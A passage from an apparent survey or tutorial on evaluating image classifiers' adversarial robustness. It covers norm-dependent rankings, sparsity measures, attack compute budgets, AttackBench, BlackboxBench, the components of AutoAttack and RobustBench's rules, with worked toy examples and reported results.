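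Some changes of rank matter more than others. Under ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of networks that swapped places only at limits above the usual one, so much of the movement probably happens at smaller limits, where ordinary accuracy has more influence on the order. Some of the movement may also be noise. At 4/255, three of the ten ImageNet networks scored 53.9%, 53.8% and 53.0% on 1,000 pictures, so different results on a handful of pictures could reorder them.

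The norm makes a bigger difference. Scionis and colleagues based their ranking of defences under each norm, mentioned earlier, on the area under the robustness curve, so it does not depend on a single limit. Five of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks placed as follows:

| Norm used in training | Rank under ℓ0 | Rank under ℓ1 | Rank under ℓ2 | Rank under ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
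| ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

The model specialized for ℓ∞ had 66.5% robust accuracy at the usual ℓ∞ limit but only 9.1% at the usual ℓ1 limit. The model specialized for ℓ1 had 35.5% at the ℓ∞ limit and 52.0% at the ℓ1 limit. Training against several norms did not guarantee a high rank under all of them.

The rankings of the ten ImageNet networks were much more consistent across norms. The same five networks took the top five places under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2, and four of them were also in the top five under ℓ∞. All ten were trained against ℓ∞ changes. This suggests that the disagreement on CIFAR-10 comes largely from mixing networks trained for different norms, and a leaderboard that ranks such a mix under one norm favours the networks trained for that norm.

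### Different measures of sparsity

A tester who wants to know how sparse an attack's changes are has to choose a measure. Duhme and colleagues think ℓ0 is too strict, because it counts a value that has moved by an invisible amount just like one that has moved across its whole range. They use two measures that look at how evenly the total change is distributed. For a perturbation whose N absolute changes, in increasing order, are c₁ to c_N, these are:

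- Gini index = 1 − 2 Σ (cₖ / ‖c‖₁) · (N − k + ½) / N
- Hoyer measure = (√N − ‖c‖₁ / ‖c‖₂) / (√N − 1)

Both equal 0 if every value changes by the same amount and are highest if only one value changes. They can disagree with ℓ0 about which of two changes is sparser. Here are two ways to flip the original toy picture, whose margin is 0.8:

| Change | ℓ0 | Gini | Hoyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 and 0.20 on two values | 2 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
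| 0.20 on one value and 0.001 on the other eight | 9 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

The first change is sparser under ℓ0, and the second is sparser under the other two measures.

Duhme and colleagues report such a reversal between two real attacks, the ℓ1 version of PGD from *Mind the box* and AFW. AFW handles other norms, so they ran it with p = 1.01 to approximate ℓ1. In their direct comparison, they describe the PGD version as sparser than AFW under the Gini and Hoyer measures but less sparse under ℓ0 for most networks. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe AFW as sparser under Gini and Hoyer. This contradiction makes their paper weak evidence that the reversal happened with these two attacks, though the toy example proves that a reversal is possible.

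The Gini and Hoyer measures are useful for describing a perturbation, but they cannot replace ℓ0 as a limit. Multiplying a perturbation by ten leaves both unchanged, so neither limits how much the attacker may change the input.

### Whether a small ℓ1 change has to be concentrated

The ℓ1 norm doesn't require changes to be sparse, but researchers often use ℓ1 attacks to get sparse changes because putting the whole change into the most sensitive values is efficient. Duhme and colleagues found that ℓp attacks with p close to 1 had to alter almost the whole picture when the network had been trained for robustness.

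Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested this directly. They kept the ℓ1 limit fixed, at 4 for CIFAR pictures and 20 for ImageNet, and capped how far any single colour value could move, tightening the cap in stages from 1 to 2/255. They ran three attacks on each of six networks without robustness training, giving 18 combinations, and counted successes only on pictures that the network had classified correctly.

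In all 18 cases, the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success under some cap of 32/255 or less. At the tightest caps that met this standard, the median attack kept 97% of its success while its largest single change fell by 80%. The effective number of changed values, ‖δ‖₁² / ‖δ‖₂², nearly tripled. In the toy picture, this number is 9 for the dense change and about 2 for the sparse one.

A capped attack might look less concentrated only because it uses less of its ℓ1 limit. To check this, Shirian and colleagues reran the uncapped attack on each picture with the same total change the capped attack had used. On one ImageNet network, the largest single change was typically 0.457 without the cap and 0.016 with it, so the capped attack had spread its change more widely.

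The attack had to respect the cap during the search. On CIFAR-10, the FMN attack succeeded on only 3.8% of pictures when its finished perturbations were clipped to a cap of 16/255, compared with 91.9% when it respected the cap from the start.

These percentages depend on how good the uncapped attack was. On one ImageNet network, the ℓ1 version of PGD succeeded on 63.5% of pictures without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every change allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped attack must have missed many adversarial examples. The comparison is more trustworthy on CIFAR-10, where the same attack without a cap succeeded on 96.2% of pictures, close to the 98.5% for the full AutoAttack ensemble.

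The results were mixed on networks trained for robustness. On two networks trained against ℓ∞ changes, the ℓ1 version of PGD lost more than 5% of its success under every cap. Another attack, SLIDE, lost little of its success under a cap of 4/255 on the ImageNet network, but even without a cap it had broken only 6.0% of pictures, compared with 20.8% for PGD. On a network trained against ℓ1 changes, PGD kept 97% of its success under a cap of 32/255. A tester therefore needs an ℓ0 limit to produce sparse changes and an explicit cap to prevent large ones, because an ℓ1 limit does not reliably do either.

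## Giving every attack the same computing budget

Most attacks find more adversarial examples the longer they run, so a fair comparison needs a limit on computation as well as on the perturbation. Limiting the number of iterations is not enough because, as Cinà and colleagues point out, an iteration takes more computation in some attacks than in others. An iteration of PGD takes a forward pass and a backward pass, while an iteration of random search takes only a forward pass. Some attacks also restart from several points, and others include an additional search. Carlini and Wagner's attack, for example, adds a term for perturbation size to a term for misclassification, and has to repeat the whole optimisation to find a good weight between them.

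The amount of computation an attack uses also depends on its implementation. To get the gradient of the difference between two logits, some implementations compute each logit's gradient separately, which takes two backward passes instead of one.

### Queries, forward-pass units, FLOPs and seconds

Suppose a gradient attack takes 1,000 steps, each with one forward and one backward pass. That is 2,000 queries, or 3,000 forward-pass units, since a backward pass counts double. A random search that tries 2,000 changes makes 2,000 forward passes, which is 2,000 by either measure. The two attacks therefore use the same number of queries, but the gradient attack uses 50% more forward-pass units. To keep it within 2,000 units, we would have to stop it after 666 steps.

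Whether queries or forward-pass units better measure an attack's computation depends on what the backward pass computes. In a layer that multiplies n inputs by a grid of weights to get m outputs, the forward pass needs about nm multiplications. The backward pass needs another nm to find how the loss depends on the layer's inputs, and another nm to find how it depends on the weights (the weight gradients). Training needs both results, so people usually count a backward pass as two forward passes. An attack changes the image, not the weights, so it needs only the first result. Queries are the better measure if the code skips the weight gradients, because a backward pass then takes about as much computation as a forward pass, but forward-pass units are better if the code computes the weight gradients anyway.

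Cinà and colleagues list forward and backward passes separately, so readers can convert between the units. These counts are averages per image on CIFAR-10 for four implementations with a limit of 2,000 queries. DDN and EAD are minimum-norm attacks, and APGD is AutoAttack's variant of PGD.

| Attack | Forward | Backward | Queries | Forward-pass units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD (ℓ∞) | 775 | 755 | 1,530 | 2,285 |
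| Carlini and Wagner (ℓ∞) | 1,321 | 640 | 1,961 | 2,601 |
| DDN (ℓ2) | 998 | 998 | 1,996 | 2,994 |
| EAD, in one library (ℓ1) | 334 | 1,665 | 1,999 | 3,664 |

The last three rows are within 2% of each other in queries. Measured in forward-pass units, EAD uses 41% more computation than Carlini and Wagner's attack because this version makes five backward passes for every forward pass.

Neither unit reflects the size of the network. A pass through a large network may need a hundred times as much arithmetic as a pass through a small one, but both count as one query. FLOPs, the number of additions and multiplications, capture this difference. They are useful when an attack uses a second network, or when the amount of arithmetic in a pass varies with the input, as it does for language models. But they leave out the time a computer spends moving data, and they don't show how much of the work can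 run in parallel. Ten runs of 100 steps use the same number of FLOPs as one run of 1,000 steps, but the ten runs can go in parallel, while the steps within a run have to go one at a time.

Wall-clock time includes work outside the network, such as projecting a change back within its limit, but it also depends on the hardware and on how the programmer organised the code. BIM is nearly the same algorithm as PGD, and the versions that Cinà and colleagues tested under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10 made almost identical numbers of passes, yet BIM took 692 seconds and PGD took 282. When they ran the attacks on one image at a time, BIM took 10.2 seconds and PGD took 10.0. The larger gap probably comes from how the two libraries handle batches, since only the library with the faster version could give each image in a batch its own perturbation limit.

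A limit on queries is the easiest budget to enforce and to reproduce on another machine. Testers should still publish the numbers of forward and backward passes separately, because readers can't recover them from the total.

### How AttackBench counts

AttackBench puts each network inside a wrapper, a piece of code that passes pictures in and results out and counts every forward and backward pass. For each image, the procedure is:

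1. Set the counter to zero.
2. Run the attack on the wrapped network, without changing the attack's code.
3. Whenever the attack produces an adversarial example, keep it if it is the closest to the original so far.
4. At 2,000 passes, stop giving the attack useful information.
5. Record the smallest perturbation found and the number of passes used.

The fourth step is awkward because halting an attack from outside could crash its code, and the images in a batch may reach the limit at different times. The wrapper therefore lets the attack continue, but once an image reaches the limit, it reports that the image is correctly classified and returns a gradient of zero, so the attack's remaining steps achieve nothing for that image.

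Keeping the best example matters because some published code returns the last one. A minimum-norm attack often crosses back and forth over the boundary between two labels. If it finds adversarial examples at distances of 0.31, 0.22 and then 0.26, code that returns the last one reports a perturbation 18% larger than the smallest one found. Cinà and colleagues remove this handicap because they want to compare search methods. A tester who runs the same code without the wrapper may get worse results.

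The limit of 2,000 queries corresponds to 1,000 steps of an ordinary gradient attack, a common choice in earlier papers. It suits some attacks less well. Most versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack run for 10,000 steps by default, so Cinà and colleagues had to shorten the attack to fit its whole search within the limit. Its score therefore applies only to 2,000 queries, and it might do better with the computation its designers intended.

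The wrapper also tracks only the computation done by the network inside it, so an attack that did most of its work on its own copy of the network would appear to use almost no computation.

### Making a fixed-budget attack find the smallest change

To compare fixed-budget attacks with minimum-norm ones, Cinà and colleagues run each fixed-budget attack at ten perturbation limits per image. They start at 1 under ℓ2 and 1/255 under ℓ∞. If the attack fails, they double the limit, and if it succeeds, they halve it. Once they have one limit where the attack fails and one where it succeeds, they keep trying the midpoint between the closest such pair.

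On the original toy picture, a perfect ℓ2 attack would succeed at any limit above 0.1298. The search would go like this:

| Run | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0000 | success |
| 2 | 0.5000 | success |
| 3 | 0.2500 | success |
| 4 | 0.1250 | failure |
| 5 | 0.1875 | success |
| 6 | 0.1563 | success |
| 7 | 0.1406 | success |
| 8 | 0.1328 | success |
| 9 | 0.1289 | failure |
| 10 | 0.1309 | success |

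The answer, 0.1309, is within 1% of the true minimum. All ten runs have to share the 2,000 queries, so each gets about 200, or 100 steps of PGD, while a minimum-norm attack can run 1,000 steps in one continuous search. This puts fixed-budget attacks at a disadvantage, although APGD still ranked near the top under several norms. Restarts make the problem worse, as in one library's version of APGD, which restarts five times at each limit instead of running once and used up its queries before reaching the smaller limits.

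Scionis and colleagues avoid the ten separate runs with a modified APGD that changes its perturbation limit as it runs. It lowers the limit towards the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation found so far after a success, and raises it after a failure. Unlike the ten-run search, which starts again at each limit, the modified attack keeps its progress when the limit changes.

If only one perturbation limit matters, neither method is needed. A fixed-budget attack can use all 2,000 queries at that limit, and testing it through a ten-run search would understate its strength.

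### Stopping early

Because AutoAttack stops working on an image once it is broken, its cost varies widely. Across 30 networks and three norms, Scionis and colleagues found averages from 183 to 7,566 queries per image. Five of their results show the pattern:

| Network and norm | Robust accuracy | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ0, tested under ℓ∞ | 0.0% | 183 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ0, tested under ℓ2 | 7.4% | 903 |
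| ImageNet, trained against ℓ∞, tested under ℓ∞ | 29.5% | 2,961 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ∞, tested under ℓ∞ | 51.0% | 5,074 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ2, tested under ℓ2 | 77.1% | 7,566 |

These numbers lie almost on a straight line. They fit about 9,800 queries for an image that survives and about 190 for one that does not. The second figure is roughly what a single 100-step gradient attack uses, so the first attack in AutoAttack probably breaks most of the images that do not survive.

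Stopping early saves computation without changing robust accuracy at the chosen limit, because one successful attack is enough to count an image as broken. But it makes AutoAttack's computing budget ambiguous, since the number of queries varies by image. A rival attack given 4,000 queries per image has fewer than AutoAttack uses on an image that survives, and far more than AutoAttack uses on one it breaks.

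AutoAttack can therefore use more or fewer queries than the fixed-size ensembles of Scionis and colleagues. On the network in the last row of the table, their smallest ensemble left the same 77.1% robust accuracy as AutoAttack, with 4,000 queries instead of 7,566. On one ImageNet network under ℓ1, AutoAttack left 3.0% after an average of 453 queries, while their ensembles left 4.0% after 4,000 and 3.2% after 12,000. With those queries, however, their ensembles produce a whole robustness curve. They cannot drop an image at the first success, since a smaller perturbation may still exist. To draw a curve for AutoAttack, Scionis and colleagues had to run it at ten perturbation sizes on each network. A fair report gives both the average number of queries per image and the maximum allowed.

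Equal budgets suit comparisons between attacks, but they waste queries when attacks are combined into an ensemble. Scionis and colleagues build an ensemble by repeatedly giving more queries to whichever attack brings the largest improvement per extra query. Under ℓ1, the FMN attack gets 100 queries for its main run even when the whole ensemble has a budget of 12,000. Each of two versions of their modified APGD gets 1,000, plus thousands more for restarts.

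### Access to the network is part of the budget

A count of passes leaves out how much the attacker learns from each one. On the toy classifier, a white-box attacker gets all nine slopes of the margin from one forward and one backward pass. A score-based attacker, who sees only the confidence in each label, can find the same slopes by raising each colour value slightly in turn, which takes ten forward passes. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 colour values, this method would need 3,073 forward passes for a single gradient, more than AttackBench allows for an entire attack. Practical score-based attacks use rough gradient estimates or random search instead, and decision-based attacks get even less information from each pass.

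Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, compared 29 black-box attacks that query the target network and 30 transfer attacks, which do not. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on a surrogate, a network that the attacker owns, and hopes that they also fool the target. For the query-based attacks, Zheng and colleagues report the success rate and the average and median number of queries. They count an untargeted decision-based attack as a failure on any image that needs more than 10,000 queries.

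An average number of queries means little unless we know the query cap and how failures are counted. Suppose an attack breaks half the images in 100 queries each and never breaks the rest. Its average is 100 if we leave out the failures. If we count them at the cap, the average is 5,050 with a cap of 10,000 and 1,050 with a cap of 2,000. This is a realistic worry, because Zheng and colleagues found some images on which every attack either failed or needed many queries. When they plotted the regions that the network assigns to each label, these images tended to lie far from any boundary.

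Surrogate models also make budgets harder to compare. The best decision-based attack in BlackboxBench, CISA, and the best score-based one, MCG, both use a surrogate to guess a good direction before they query the target. Zheng and colleagues count only queries to the target, so their totals leave out the computation used to train and run the surrogate. This count suits an attacker who faces a paid or monitored service, where queries cost money or attract attention. But it doesn't show which algorithm searches more efficiently, because an attack with a surrogate starts with information that a plain random search such as Square Attack lacks. Attacks with and without surrogates therefore belong in separate rankings.

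Transfer attacks have no query limit, but they still use computation. Zheng and colleagues note that the most promising group of these attacks adjusts the surrogate before the attack begins, which takes extra computation. Extra iterations can even weaken an attack, as they did for several transfer attacks that build up momentum from past gradients. A white-box attacker can guard against this by keeping the best example found so far, but a transfer attacker never sees the target's output and so cannot tell which example is best.

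### When an equal budget is too small

A budget can be the same for every attack or network and still be too small. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 42 pretrained image networks with a "10-step" version of PGD and then with a "200-step" version. They left each network's weights unchanged and trained only a final layer to sort images into 100 ImageNet classes. The ℓ2 limit was 0.25. Both versions used five restarts for each of two step sizes, so the "10-step" attack took 100 steps per image, or about 200 queries, and the "200-step" attack took 2,000 steps, or about 4,000 queries.

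Under the short attack, the network ViT-B/16 kept the right label on 60.1% of the pictures it had originally classified correctly. Under the long attack, it kept only 8.4%. DINO ViT-S/16 lost only 2.0 percentage points, but 17 of the 42 networks lost at least 20. According to the main text, the short attack took 2.15 GPU-hours and the long one took 41.03. An appendix describes the same two figures as a range of running times per network, but the main text's explanation fits better because the running time rose 19-fold while the number of steps rose 20-fold.

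The score under the short attack did not predict these losses. Its rank correlation with the later loss was −0.006, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Huang and colleagues found a much better predictor in measurements that the short attack already produces. They compare three drops in the margin: the largest drop that the gradient at the original picture predicts within the limit, the actual drop after one full-length step, and the drop that PGD reaches. They define drift as the difference between the last two, divided by the predicted drop.

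Here are two invented pictures with the same result under the short attack:

| | Picture A | Picture B |
|---|---|---|
| Original margin | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Predicted drop | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Drop after one step | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Drop after short PGD | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Margin left | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Drift | 0 | 0.5 |

On picture A, PGD gained nothing over a single step. On picture B, it kept finding larger drops as it changed direction, so a longer run has a better chance of removing the remaining margin of 0.1. In units of the predicted drop, the remaining margin is λ + κ − 1 − ρ, where λ is the original margin and κ is how far the single step fell short of the prediction. The drift, ρ, is the extra drop PGD gained by changing direction, and it is the only term a longer run can change. For picture B, this gives 1.2 + 0.4 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.1.

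Across the 42 networks, each network's median drift had a rank correlation of 0.811 with its later loss, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.95. The interval is wide because many of the networks belong to the same few families. On 11 further networks, the correlation was 0.882. If a tester could run the long attack on only 11 of the original 42, they would find 11 of the 17 fragile networks by choosing those with the most drift. They would find five by choosing those with the best short-attack scores, about as many as by choosing at random.

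Part of the loss may come from how Huang and colleagues set up the short attack. One of the two step sizes was a tenth of the perturbation limit, so ten steps could cover at most the length of the limit, and half of the runs may have stopped too early. But drift predicted the losses just as well when they used a version of APGD with 10 and 100 steps, so the pattern does not depend on those fixed step sizes.

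Even 200 steps were not always enough. Huang and colleagues also ran a 500-step attack on all 42 networks, and on five of them they checked which pictures it broke that had survived 200 steps. It broke 27.9% of the survivors with both a large one-step shortfall and a large drift, and none of those with little of either.

Four networks trained for robustness were no less accurate under the long attacks than under the short ones. This only weakly supports using short attacks on robust networks in general, because the perturbation limit of 0.25 is a twelfth of the usual ℓ2 limit on ImageNet and left these networks plenty of margin.

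## Running the standard test for dense changes

Researchers who test robustness to ℓ2 or ℓ∞ changes usually run AutoAttack. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) calls testing new defences on it an "unwritten rule", and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as RobustBench's standard tool. Its usual version runs four attacks in a fixed order:

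| Attack | What it searches for | Length of run |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | any wrong label | 100 steps |
| APGD-T | nine wrong labels, one at a time | 9 × 100 steps |
| FAB-T | the smallest change that gives each of nine wrong labels | 9 × 100 steps |
| Square Attack | any wrong label, without gradients | up to 5,000 forward passes |

Croce and Hein fixed all the other settings, so a tester supplies only the network, the pictures, the norm and the perturbation limit.

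### How Auto-PGD sets its step size

The first two attacks use Auto-PGD (APGD), the variant of PGD that shortens its steps as it goes. APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, long enough to take a colour value from one end of its allowed range to the other. Each step has two parts:

z = Π( xₖ + η · sₖ )

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + 0.75 (z − xₖ) + 0.25 (xₖ − xₖ₋₁) )

Here η is the step size, and sₖ is the sign of the gradient under ℓ∞ or the gradient rescaled to length 1 under ℓ2. The point z is where plain PGD would go next. APGD goes three quarters of the way there and adds a quarter of its previous move, a term called momentum.

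Suppose a colour value starts at 0.50 and ε is 0.06, so the value must stay between 0.44 and 0.56. The first step, of size 0.12, raises the value, and the projection limits it to 0.56. If the gradient then changes sign, plain PGD would move the value down to 0.44, while APGD would move it to 0.56 − 0.75 × 0.12 + 0.25 × 0.06 = 0.485.

In a run of 100 steps, APGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size at a checkpoint if either of these is true:

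- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, APGD returns to the picture with the highest loss so far. In the example, it halves the step size if fewer than 17 of the first 22 steps raise the loss. If only 15 do, the step size drops from 0.12 to 0.06, and the search continues from the best picture. A run that halves its step size at every checkpoint ends with steps of ε/128.

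The checkpoints are fixed fractions of the run, so a longer run takes more steps exploring with a large step size. Croce and Hein found that the loss rose more slowly in longer runs but ended higher. A tester should therefore choose the number of steps in advance, because stopping a 1,000-step run after 100 steps would give a worse result than a run planned for 100.

### Why the loss function matters more than the step size

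APGD-CE uses the cross-entropy loss. If pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to label i, the gradient of this loss is

∇L = −(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ ∇zᵢ

where the sum runs over the wrong labels. The weights on the wrong labels add up to 1 − p_y, so every term shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the true label. This is why PGD could not move the toy picture after we multiplied the logits by 200.

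Croce and Hein designed another loss, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), to avoid this problem:

DLR = −( z_y − max z_i ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

The maximum is over the wrong labels, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. The DLR loss needs at least three labels, so we add a third label, "lake", to the toy classifier, with a logit of 0.8 for the beach picture. The other logits are still 2.4 for "beach" and 1.6 for "harbour", so the DLR loss is −0.8 / 1.6 = −0.5.

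| Logits multiplied by | Margin | 1 − p_y | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.39 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.00034 | −0.5 |
| 100 | 80 | 1.8 × 10⁻³⁵ | −0.5 |
| 200 | 160 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷⁰ | −0.5 |

The smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the cross-entropy gradient rounds to exactly zero once the multiplier reaches about 130. With 16-bit numbers, this would happen at about 21. The DLR loss and its gradient stay the same because the multiplier cancels out. The denominator uses the third-highest logit because using the second-highest would make the loss −1 for every correctly classified picture, leaving nothing to maximise.

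The CIFAR-10 defence with oversized logits, mentioned earlier, had an accuracy of 81.30% without an attack. APGD-CE lowered it only to 79.67%, while APGD-T, which uses a version of the DLR loss, lowered it to 41.16%.

To separate the effect of the loss from that of the step size, Croce and Hein ran PGD and APGD with three losses on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. They gave each attack 100 steps and five restarts. The margin loss in this table is the margin with its sign reversed. The PGD row shows the version that most often did best, which used momentum and a step size of ε/4.

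| Average robust accuracy | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Switching from PGD to APGD lowered the average by one or two points, while switching APGD's loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered it by more than five. The plain margin loss did nearly as well as DLR on average, but it was 21 points worse on one network and never more than 5 points better.

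APGD did worse than PGD on some networks, and on most of these PGD worked best with a fixed step size of 2ε. Steps that long make PGD behave more like a random search, so Croce and Hein suspect that these networks' defences make gradients misleading.

The ensemble includes the cross-entropy loss because it is widely used and gave the best results on networks with random outputs. Raising this loss lowers the network's confidence in the true label, so its answer is more likely to still be wrong on the next random draw.

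### Targeted attacks, FAB and Square Attack

An untargeted attack pushes the picture towards whichever wrong label currently looks easiest to reach, but that label may turn out to be unreachable. APGD-T instead makes nine runs, each aimed at a different one of the nine wrong labels with the highest logits on the original picture. These runs cover every wrong label on CIFAR-10, but only nine of the 999 on ImageNet.

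For a target label t, the numerator of the loss becomes z_y − z_t. If t had the third-highest logit, the original denominator would equal this numerator and the loss would be constant. The targeted version therefore replaces z₍₃₎ with the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits.

Croce and Hein compared nine targeted runs with five untargeted restarts. The targeted runs gave lower robust accuracy on 35 of 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet. On one of those networks, robust accuracy fell from 48.41% with the untargeted restarts to 35.93% with the targeted runs. On handwritten digits, the untargeted version was usually slightly better.

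FAB, short for Fast Adaptive Boundary, is a minimum-norm attack. It treats the boundary between two labels as if it were flat and moves the picture to the nearest point on it. In the toy classifier the boundary is flat, so FAB reaches it in one step, at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.05. In a deep network the boundary curves, so FAB repeats the calculation from each new point while pulling the picture back towards the original. AutoAttack counts the result as a success if the perturbation is within the limit.

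Untargeted FAB computes the gradient of every logit at every step, which is impractical with ImageNet's 1,000 labels. The targeted version, FAB-T, computes only the gradient of the difference between the true label's logit and the target label's.

Square Attack uses only the network's scores, so useless gradients don't stop it. It picks a square region of the picture at random, changes the colours inside it, and keeps the change if the loss improves. The squares start large and shrink during the search. However, 5,000 random tries may still be too few.

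### The cascade and its three versions

AutoAttack drops a picture once an attack breaks it, so each attack runs only on the pictures that survived the earlier ones. If none of the attacks involves chance, their order does not affect the final robust accuracy. The order does affect the total amount of computation, so it makes sense to run the attack that needs the least computation first and leave the 5,000 passes of Square Attack until last.

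The later attacks in the cascade are easy to misjudge, because an attack that works well alone may break almost nothing that the earlier ones miss. On the most robust CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein tested, Square Attack alone lowered accuracy from 89.69% to 66.63%. But APGD-T alone lowered it to 59.54%, and the full ensemble lowered it to 59.53%, a difference of one picture in 10,000.

AutoAttack's code offers three versions:

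- **Standard** runs the four attacks in the table at the start of this section.
- **Plus** adds untargeted versions of APGD with the DLR loss and of FAB, and uses five restarts for the untargeted gradient attacks. It is slower.
- **Rand** is for networks with random outputs. It runs only the untargeted APGD attacks, one with each loss, and averages 20 gradients at every step.

The rand version leaves out FAB because FAB returns images on or very near the decision boundary, where a small random variation in the network can restore the correct label. A robust accuracy should be reported with the name of the version that produced it.

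### The re-evaluation of published defences

In Croce and Hein's 2020 retest of 49 networks, eight had robust accuracy more than 30 percentage points below the published figure. The largest drop was from a published 64.25% to zero, for a network that classifies handwritten digits.

These corrections changed which defences looked best. Of the CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255, the one with the highest published robust accuracy fell from 68.7% to 36.45%. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. Seven newer networks had higher published figures than Mądry's but scored lower under AutoAttack. Someone choosing a defence by its published score could easily have picked one that was worse than the method it was meant to improve on.

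APGD-T alone gave a lower figure than the published one for 45 of the 49 networks, compared with 39 for FAB-T, 21 for APGD-CE and 17 for Square Attack. Croce and Hein also used averaged gradients to obtain nine results for defences with random outputs. All nine were below the published figures, seven of them by more than 10 points.

AutoAttack can still lower accuracy much further than plain PGD does. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained with a fast one-step method kept 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD but only 42.43% under AutoAttack.

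### RobustBench's rules

Croce and colleagues admit a network to RobustBench only if it meets three conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero. This excludes defences that round the input to a few coarse levels.
- It gives the same output every time for the same input.
- It does not run an optimisation of its own while classifying a picture, since computing gradients through one is very difficult or expensive.

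Croce and colleagues argue that defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust. They admit that the rules could discourage some lines of research, and promise to relax them if someone develops a reliable standard test for the excluded designs. The leaderboard therefore ranks only networks that are easy to attack with gradients, and a defence's absence from it is not evidence of weakness.

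Designers must also publish a paper on their defence and share the trained network with RobustBench, though not necessarily with the public. RobustBench then runs AutoAttack itself. It can temporarily list a network based on the designers' own AutoAttack result, but marks that result as unverified.

Anyone may submit a stronger attack on a listed network. For the leading CIFAR-10 network in 2021, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 66.58%, and the lowest known figure was 66.56%. AutoAttack's code warns the tester if a network breaks one of the three conditions.

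AutoAttack's results on these networks vary little between runs. Croce and colleagues ran it with four random seeds on each of four networks, and the standard deviation of robust accuracy was at most 0.018 points. A run took between 1.6 and 15.1 hours on a single graphics processor. On ImageNet, they use a fixed set of 5,000 images to save time. They also fix the versions of the software libraries, because different versions had changed ordinary accuracy by up to 0.16 points.

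A position on the leaderboard means little without a date. In late 2020, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* listed a top robust accuracy of 65.87% on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, and four defences below 2%. A network with 60.04% ranked fourth. The same network, with the same score, is 29th in a later copy of the leaderboard that includes papers from 2022, which Carlini reproduces in *Initial Query*. In August 2025, the software index Ecosyste.ms listed 31 March 2025 as the date of the most recent change to RobustBench's code.

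### What a tester can leave out

In 2025, Melis, Scionis and colleagues, in *Less Is More*, measured how much each attack adds to AutoAttack. They tested 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures on three robust networks from RobustBench and on a fourth network whose defence masks its gradients. These are their results under ℓ∞ at 8/255, without random starting points or averaged gradients:

| Network | APGD-CE | + APGD-T | + FAB-T | + Square Attack | Queries, first two attacks | Queries, all four |
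|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 28.6% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 1,440 | 6,683 |
| PreActResNet-18 | 38.8% | 41.4% | 41.4% | 41.4% | 1,260 | 5,792 |
| XCiT-L12 | 40.3% | 41.8% | 41.9% | 41.9% | 1,262 | 5,755 |
| Masked gradients | 64.3% | 75.6% | 75.6% | 86.5% | 629 | 1,818 |

The percentages are attack success rates over all 1,000 pictures, and probably include pictures the network misclassified without any attack. The last two columns are averages per picture.

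On the three robust networks, the last two attacks succeeded on at most one more picture in 1,000, and leaving them out reduced the number of queries by about 78%. On the network with masked gradients, Square Attack added almost 11 percentage points to the success rate. Melis and colleagues therefore recommend running only the two APGD attacks on ordinary robust networks, and running the full ensemble when a tester suspects masked gradients.

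The weakness of this advice is that the tester has to know which kind of network they have, and Square Attack is one of the main ways to find out. Melis and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only CIFAR-10, and Croce and Hein got quite different results on handwritten digits. Square Attack did at least as well as any of the gradient attacks on all nine digit networks. On one, neither APGD attack lowered accuracy below 94.58%, while Square Attack lowered it to 91.42%. The two APGD attacks together might have done better than either alone, but a tester who dropped Square Attack there would risk overestimating the network's robustness.

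A faster precaution is to run Square Attack on a random sample of the pictures that survive APGD. If it breaks none of n pictures, the tester can be about 95% confident that it would break fewer than 3/n of the survivors. For a network with a robust accuracy of 68%, a sample of about 1,000 survivors is enough to rule out a drop of more than 0.2 points, RobustBench's threshold for a warning. On the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 pictures, this would cut Square Attack's computation by about 85%.

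Melis and colleagues also found that random starting points and averaged gradients usually changed the success rate by 0.1 points or less, and not always for the better. This is a good reason to leave out averaging on ordinary networks, but not on defences with random outputs, which averaging is meant for and which they did not test.

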